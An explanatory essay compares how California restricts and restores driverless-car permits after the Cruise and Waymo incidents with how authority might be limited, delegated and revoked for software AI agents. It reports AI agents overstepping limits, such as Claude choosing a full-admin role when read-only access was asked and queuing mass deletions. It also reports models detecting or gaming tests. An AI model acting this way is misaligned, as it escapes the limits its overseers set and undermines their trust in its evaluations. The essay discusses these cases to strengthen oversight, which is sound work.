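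Cruise's own account differs. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents. In summarising the findings, Cruise says its staff played, or attempted to play, a 45-second video that included the pullover. The firm found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that the firm still criticised the staff because they "did not verbally point out" the dragging while poor video links kept officials from seeing it.

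Whichever account of the video is right, Cruise could have used one spoken sentence to tell the DMV what had happened. The law firm's report is also a company document. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, points out in a Stanford CIS commentary that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. The report contains long quotations from Cruise's internal discussions but nothing about GM's.

Cruise left the dragging out of its first report but, Smith notes, mentioned it in its 30-day report to NHTSA. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay $500,000.

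### The suspension and its consequences

The DMV had already halved Cruise's San Francisco fleet of 300 driverless cars in August 2023, after one struck a fire engine, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023).

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing, with immediate effect and no end date. The department's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the performance of the cars and the misrepresentation of safety information among the grounds. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. It soon stopped its driverless service in the rest of the country too.

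By January 2024 the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating Cruise, Smart Cities Dive reported. The California Public Utilities Commission had opened its own case, which Cruise had offered to settle. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless service in California.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless cars 22 days after the collision, and they could operate until then. The missing footage explains at most half of that delay, because the DMV had the full video for the last 11 days.

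Dependence on Cruise's own reports also made the permits harder to restore. Engineers can test whether new software keeps a car still after it hits someone, but a regulator that no longer trusts a company's reports has little reason to trust its test results. It needs evidence from other sources, such as police reports, other agencies or its own tests.

### California's current powers

The rules California adopted in April 2026 give the DMV more options between a warning and a full suspension. It can reduce the fleet, the hours of operation or the ODD, or require a test driver on board. It normally gives 30 days' notice before restricting, suspending or revoking a permit, but it can act immediately if the cars pose an "imminent hazard" or the manufacturer has misrepresented safety information. After an immediate order, the manufacturer has five days to request a hearing. Asking for one doesn't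 suspend the order, but the DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request.

The DMV used these powers against Waymo on 11 November 2026, six days after three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone. The order covered only freeways, so Waymo could continue its service on other streets. Potter reports that the public learned of the order on 17 November.

The rules also reduce the DMV's dependence on what a company chooses to disclose. After a credible report from the public or another agency, the DMV can demand details of every incident of a given type, including videos and software versions. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent.

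The rules still have two weaknesses. If an officer stops the car, only the manufacturer has to send the notice to the DMV, whereas in other cases the officer must send a copy too. The crash recorder must keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but it doesn't have to keep any from afterward, which is when the Cruise car dragged the woman. The DMV can ask for later footage, but this requirement doesn't guarantee that it exists.

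The DMV may also immediately suspend vehicles under an open federal recall of their automated driving system. This lets it act before a repair is ready, but it also gives companies a reason to delay declaring a recall. A regulator could reduce that incentive by treating prompt disclosure leniently and concealment harshly.

### The school-bus recall

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for buses and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the defect and mentions features Waymo had designed to avoid delaying priority vehicles. The affected software was released on 20 August, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*.

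NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report of an incident in Atlanta. Waymo released corrected software on 5 November and wrote to reassure the school district in Austin, Texas. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the district later counted 19 illegal passes, five of them after that letter.

The school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district could see the danger but had to rely on Waymo, which had authority over the cars and would have lost fares by stopping them.

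Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received the new software by 17 November, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). The recall therefore only recorded a repair Waymo had already made and took no authority away from the cars. Service had continued throughout, so there was no separate step to restore normal operation.

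Some of the five late violations may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. That can't explain the further incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026, which the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining. The update may have fixed only some versions of the problem. At least one illegal pass followed wrong information from a remote helper, and better driving software might not prevent such a pass.

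A temporary restriction would have inconvenienced passengers, but much less than pausing the whole service. Waymo could have kept its cars off streets with school-bus stops for a few hours on school days, then lifted the restriction once the updated cars had waited correctly for enough real buses.

### Narrow quickly, widen slowly

Safety engineers often prefer to restrict a system on weak evidence and to require strong evidence before restoring it. The case for acting quickly is that a company can make up for lost rides, but an injury may be permanent. The decision still depends on the cost of the restriction. A company should pause a service when

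pH > C

where p is the probability that the suspected fault is real, H is the expected daily harm if it is, and C is the daily cost of the pause. Suppose p is 10%, H is $1 million and C is $60,000. The expected harm is $100,000 a day, so the company should pause. If further tests reduce p to 5%, the expected harm drops to $50,000 and the service can resume.

In this calculation, the same threshold applies to widening limits and narrowing them, so the costs alone don't justify widening slowly. Widening should be slower because evidence of safety arrives much more slowly than evidence of danger. Suppose a faulty car mishandles one lane closure in 100, a repaired car mishandles none, and engineers are 80% sure that their fix works. A single failure proves them wrong, but raising their confidence to 99% takes about 320 closures without a failure. After one unsuccessful fix, a regulator might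 start at 50% instead, which raises the number to about 460.

A car that meets a closure every 500 miles would have to drive 160,000 miles to meet 320. Engineers can reduce that distance by seeking out closures at night or setting them up on a test track. A car banned from freeways produces no new evidence about how it handles them, so waiting alone doesn't help.

### The cost of false alarms

Restricting a fleet can do harm even when the cars stop safely. Without freeways, robotaxi trips in California may take longer and cost more, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Waymo claims an 82% reduction in injury-causing crashes. If that is right, needlessly suspending its whole service would send passengers back to more dangerous cars. The figure is a weaker argument against restricting freeway rides, because most of Waymo's driving has been on city streets.

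If a company monitors its fleet every day and the monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of days, it will cause almost four needless pauses a year. If there are also two real faults a year and it catches both, nearly two thirds of its pauses will be needless. Managers may then start to ignore it, just as pilots switch off a warning system that keeps interrupting them.

A false alarm does less harm when the restriction it triggers is narrow, so a company can act on weaker evidence. One report of a car entering a closed lane might justify keeping the fleet off that stretch of freeway for a night. Several such reports from different cities suggest a fault in the shared software and justify a wider ban.

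Authority should also be restored differently after a false alarm than after a real fault. If a video of a robotaxi running a red light turns out to be fake, the company should be able to restore service that day, because nothing needs fixing. Requiring thousands of test miles first would punish the company for someone else's mistake.

### Evidence for restoring authority

To have a restriction lifted in California, a manufacturer submits data describing how it has dealt with the problem. The California DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, and there is no mileage minimum. By contrast, a company that adds freeways to its permit for the first time has to meet the test-mile minimum and update its safety case. Regaining permission to drive on freeways can therefore be easier than getting it the first time, even though the company has already failed on those roads.

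This flexibility is useful for small or mistaken restrictions, and the DMV can still ask for more than a description of the fix. Before Waymo returns to California's freeways, the DMV wants evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). That requirement doesn't specify how many closures the cars must handle or how many failures are acceptable.

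After a real fault, the company should at least explain the cause and show that the new software handles the recorded failures. The software should also pass tests that the company's engineers haven't seen. If the engineers know that a test uses orange cones on the right, they may fix only that case, and the car could still fail when a police car blocks the left lane. Someone outside the company should therefore choose the test cases, especially if the company's earlier reports were misleading.

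The permission can then return in steps. Waymo might first operate 20 driverless cars on freeways by day, and the DMV would receive a record of every closure they encounter. The DMV should decide beforehand what would end the trial, such as one car entering an active work zone. Otherwise, Waymo could call the next failure an isolated incident, as Potter reports it largely did with the last ones.

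## Do the same methods work for software agents?

California could ban Waymo from freeways because the car uses a map to identify when it is on one, but an AI agent that works through software has no roads. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. One agent might tidy a spreadsheet, pay an invoice and email a customer within a minute, so its limits have to describe what it may do more than where it may do it.

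### What replaces the ODD

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero describe a delegated task by characteristics such as its cost, its duration, the tools and data it needs, and whether its effects are reversible. These characteristics can largely define a software agent's operating limits, as road type, speed and weather define a vehicle's in an ODD.

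| Limit | Rough counterpart for the motorway car | Example for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Permitted manoeuvres | May search for fares and pay, but not send email |
| Data | Roads it may enter | May read the calendar, but not medical records |
| Spending | Top speed | Up to £400 in total |
| Duration | Daylight only | Until 6 p.m. on Friday |
| Reversibility | Room left to stop | May make only bookings that the user can cancel |

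Tomašev and his colleagues want stricter controls on deleting a database or sending an external email than on drafting one, because mistakes are harder to undo. An agent could hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work, but in a hospital it would get access only for the task at hand, sometimes after a person approves.

An agent with a payment tool can spend £4,000 as easily as £400. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, warn that without explicit controls, a system acts to the limits of its capability instead of its authority. They want the system to refuse any action it can't confirm is authorised, which is the software equivalent of a restrictive ODD. Their report is an unratified draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops specifications for digital identity.

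### A trip for up to £400

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a trip to a conference in Berlin. The agent may read her calendar and spend up to £400 from her own card by Friday evening, but it must ask her before booking anything non-refundable.

| Proposed action | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Book a refundable flight for £220 | Permitted | It is within every limit |
| Add a refundable hotel room for £210 | Referred to the user | The total would be £430 |
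| Charge the room to her employer's card | Refused | She has no right to lend the agent that card |

The agent asks her about the hotel room because she can raise her own limit. Asking her about her employer's card would be pointless, because an agent can get authority only from someone who has it.

The limit has to cover the running total, or the agent could buy five tickets for £90 each. The final check also has to come just before payment, because a £390 fare may become £415 once the airline adds luggage.

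The card company could enforce the £400 limit even if the agent's own total was wrong, but it couldn't tell whether the agent had booked a room in Berlin, Germany, or Berlin, New Hampshire.

### The delegation credential

The airline also needs to know that the agent is acting for the user. She could give the agent her password, but then the airline couldn't tell the two apart, and the agent could do anything on the site that she could. OAuth 2.0, a common standard for giving one program limited access to an account on another, removes the need to share a password. But *AI Identity* (2026) explains that it was designed for cases where a person is present to consent and permission passes only once. Using it unchanged for agents leads to impersonation or to access keys that allow far too much.

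*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) instead proposes three linked digital tokens. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and in the third, the delegation token, the user authorises that agent to act for her. The airline checks all three before granting access. For the Berlin trip, the delegation token might contain the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The user, who signs the token |
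| Subject | This travel agent and no other |
| Scope | Refundable travel to Berlin, up to £400 in total |
| Expiry | Friday at 6 p.m. |
| Onward delegation | May pass the hotel booking to one other agent |
| Revocation | An address where the airline can check that the token is still valid |

The signature stops the agent from raising its own limit, because changing the token makes the signature invalid. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a similar credential and separates it from ownership, which ties the agent to the person responsible for it. The travel permission can therefore expire on Friday while the agent still has an owner.

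A valid signature shows that the user granted the permission, but not that she still wants the trip. If the organisers cancel the conference on Wednesday, the agent could still book a room on Thursday with a valid token. Another draft from the foundation, *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, says that current frameworks also ignore whether the person who delegated authority can still redirect or revoke it. Cars are ahead on this, since UN Regulation No. 157 requires a car to check throughout the drive that its driver is available.

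### Passing authority to a second agent

Suppose the travel agent hands the hotel search to a specialist agent. The specialist needs permission to book one refundable room in Berlin for up to £180, but it has no need to read the calendar or buy flights. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a sign-in standard, requires that permissions never grow as they pass down the chain and that services validate the whole chain:

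user's authority ⊇ travel agent's authority ⊇ hotel agent's authority

Bucci and colleagues would let an agent pass on any access it has, but no more. They oppose banning onward delegation because agents would then share credentials, and the hotel agent would end up with the travel agent's full access. Tomašev and his colleagues would set a stricter limit, letting an agent pass on only the access that the smaller task requires.

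Narrowing each permission doesn't protect the total. If the travel agent gives £300 to a hotel agent and £300 to a flight agent, each has less than £400, but together they can spend £600. Something has to keep a shared account in which

money spent + money still promised to other agents ≤ £400

An agent with several permissions can also combine them to do something that none of the people who granted them intended. Bucci and colleagues therefore want a check on an agent's combined authority at the moment it acts.

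The travel agent may also be unable to watch the hotel agent directly, for instance because they belong to different companies. Tomašev and his colleagues suggest that each agent send a signed report on the agent below it. The user would then rely on the travel agent's honesty and its ability to check the hotel agent's work.

Much of this is still only proposed. *AI Identity* finds no production-ready standard that lets every service along such a chain trace the authority back to the original person. The hotel might recognise the agent but be unable to confirm that a real traveller sent it.

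### Revocation down the chain

If the user revokes the travel agent's permission, the hotel agent should lose its permission too. Tomašev and his colleagues propose doing this automatically when a monitor detects suspicious behaviour, by invalidating every active token in the chain.

The hotel still has to find out that the permission has been revoked. It can check the revocation address before each payment, but this adds a delay, and bookings stop whenever the address is unavailable. Alternatively, it can rely on permissions that expire soon unless renewed, like the freeway permission for cars. Neither method settles what happens if the user revokes the permission while a payment is going through. Bucci and Lu call this race unavoidable and want rules set in advance on whether an action already under way may finish.

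Stopping an agent can also leave a task half finished, as when the user revokes permission after the agent has booked the flight but before it has booked the room. The agent should perhaps keep the authority to cancel the flight after losing the authority to buy anything, just as a car that is banned from freeways while driving on one still needs permission to reach the exit.

### How people supervise a coding agent

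Anthropic's measurements, published in February 2026, are some of the best evidence on how much authority people give agents. They come partly from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. At the time, users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings, and they could interrupt the agent while it worked. A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops.

| | Newer users | More experienced users |
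|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needed no approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, a news site, took the same figures to mean that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The difference between one turn in 20 and one in 11 supports either reading. To choose between them, we would need to know whether people interrupted the turns that were going wrong, which the interruption rate doesn't measure.

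Heavy users may also have differed from other users at the start. The sample for these comparisons included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. People who used the tool that often may have trusted it from the first week.

The agent also limits itself by stopping to ask the user questions. In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic found that the agent was offering the user a choice between approaches in 35% of the stops and seeking approval or confirmation before an action in 11%. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

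The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user who lets an agent work for 45 minutes is probably doing something else.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built with its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the results before using them, so the figures may be a poor guide to agents that trade shares or handle patients' records.

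### When approval stops being a check

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) presents evidence that asking for approval often achieves little. Users approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

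Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. A classifier, a program that judges each action before the agent carries it out, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They caught just six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so adding their review to the classifier would hardly have helped.

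On 14 August, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on several of its plans. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. This resembles the runtime monitors that protect aircraft, with blocking the action as the backup. But the classifier is a learned system that can make mistakes, whereas Simplex relies on a monitor simple enough to verify. After repeated blocks, control returns to a person who may be no better at spotting danger than the testers were. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

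Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own code. The drop from 17% to 5% is still a strong argument against asking users about everything. People seem to pay more attention to larger questions, since users rejected 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

Mateescu argues in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* that users must be able to decide what they delegate, and that it is a failure when authority comes from default settings without meaningful user control. Anthropic notifies users of the new default and lets them choose another setting. That is better than a silent change, but people who approve 97% of prompts may not read the notice either.

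### Reusing the research on transfer of control

In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) propose returning to older research on when a machine should act, ask or wait. This research includes the transfer-of-control strategies that Scerri and colleagues developed for their office assistant, Friday. Mirsky and colleagues' example of a modern agent is a personal assistant that may move a routine appointment but perhaps not cancel an important meeting, which is very close to what Friday did.

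They say the older models must also account for uncertain tool results, reversibility, permissions and whether the person is available. Suppose the travel agent finds two flights within the budget, one early and one late. The user's own choice would be worth £30 more to her than the agent's guess, but fares are rising by £6 an hour. The table gives the gain from each strategy compared with letting the agent choose at once.

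| Strategy | She replies in 2 hours | She replies in 9 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and wait | £30 − £12 = £18 | £30 − £54 = −£24 |
| Pay £8 to hold both fares for a day, then ask | £30 − £8 = £22 | £30 − £8 = £22 |

Holding the fares gives the agent more time to wait for an answer, as postponing a meeting did for Friday, so asking is worthwhile even when the user is on a long flight. If one hold in ten failed without the agent noticing, the gain with a nine-hour wait would drop to about £17, so the agent needs a rough estimate of how reliable its tools are.

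Permissions have to override the calculation. If both flights cost £450, the agent may not buy either, however much the delay costs. Mirsky and colleagues likewise say that greater autonomy shouldn't replace the limits a user has chosen.

The £30 also depends on the user thinking about the question. If she accepts whatever the agent lists first, asking costs money and gains nothing. Mirsky and colleagues add that it is useless to refer a decision to someone who lacks the time, context or expertise to make it.

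The proposal is promising for decisions like this one, where the agent can list its options and roughly estimate how much harm a delay would do. Mirsky and colleagues don't report a trial, and they warn that guarantees from the older models may fail if an agent misreads an instruction or a tool has unexpected effects. Friday chose from a short list of actions that its designers knew in advance, but a modern agent can write a new program halfway through a task. Nobody has estimated how useful that program would be or what it might break.

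### Where the comparison with cars fails

Some things are easier for software agents than for cars. An agent can read a price exactly, while a car has to estimate rain through a wet lens. Doing nothing is also usually safe for an agent, whereas a car that does nothing at 130 km/h is likely to crash.

Listing the approved conditions is harder for software agents. Bucci and Lu point out that an agent built on a language model works out its approach as it goes, so nobody can fully predict which permissions it will need. If the list is short, the agent constantly asks for permission, and people respond by loosening the limits. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had used a mode that skips permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about a broad class of commands.

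The same action can also be harmless or damaging depending on its destination. Uploading code to a team's private repository is routine, but uploading it to a public site may expose the company's secrets. A limit on the tool alone would apply equally to both uploads, so limits also have to cover the content and the recipient.

Harm can spread faster than a person can respond. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in an hour, a reviewer who spends ten seconds on each will need almost three hours to check them. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes in roughly 2,000 places at once and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran, but a person watching the screen, ready to stop the agent, might have been too late.

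Chains of agents make this worse. Tomašev and colleagues warn that each agent may carry out a request because it breaks no explicit rule, without checking whether it still serves the original purpose. A misunderstanding can then pass through several agents before a person notices it. Revoking the agents' permissions stops further actions, but it can't recall a confidential file that one of them has already published.

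The last and most serious difference is that a capable agent may exceed its scope because doing so helps it finish the task, whereas the motorway car leaves its ODD by accident, because it fails to notice the rain. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier caught this too. Bucci and colleagues also refer to documented cases of agents exploiting weaknesses in a system to act beyond their authority.

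An instruction to the agent is therefore a weak limit by itself. A separate component that the agent can't alter should enforce the important limits, as the card company does with the £400. How well this works depends on the component's rules, and someone still has to decide what the agent may do within them.

This also weakens the case for widening an agent's limits in stages, as developers do with cars. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models detected that they were being tested or tailored their behaviour to the tests, whereas a car doesn't brake better because it recognises the test track. They also point out that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks. For example, a hundred correctly booked train tickets would be little reason to trust the travel agent with a £5,000 trip through four countries.
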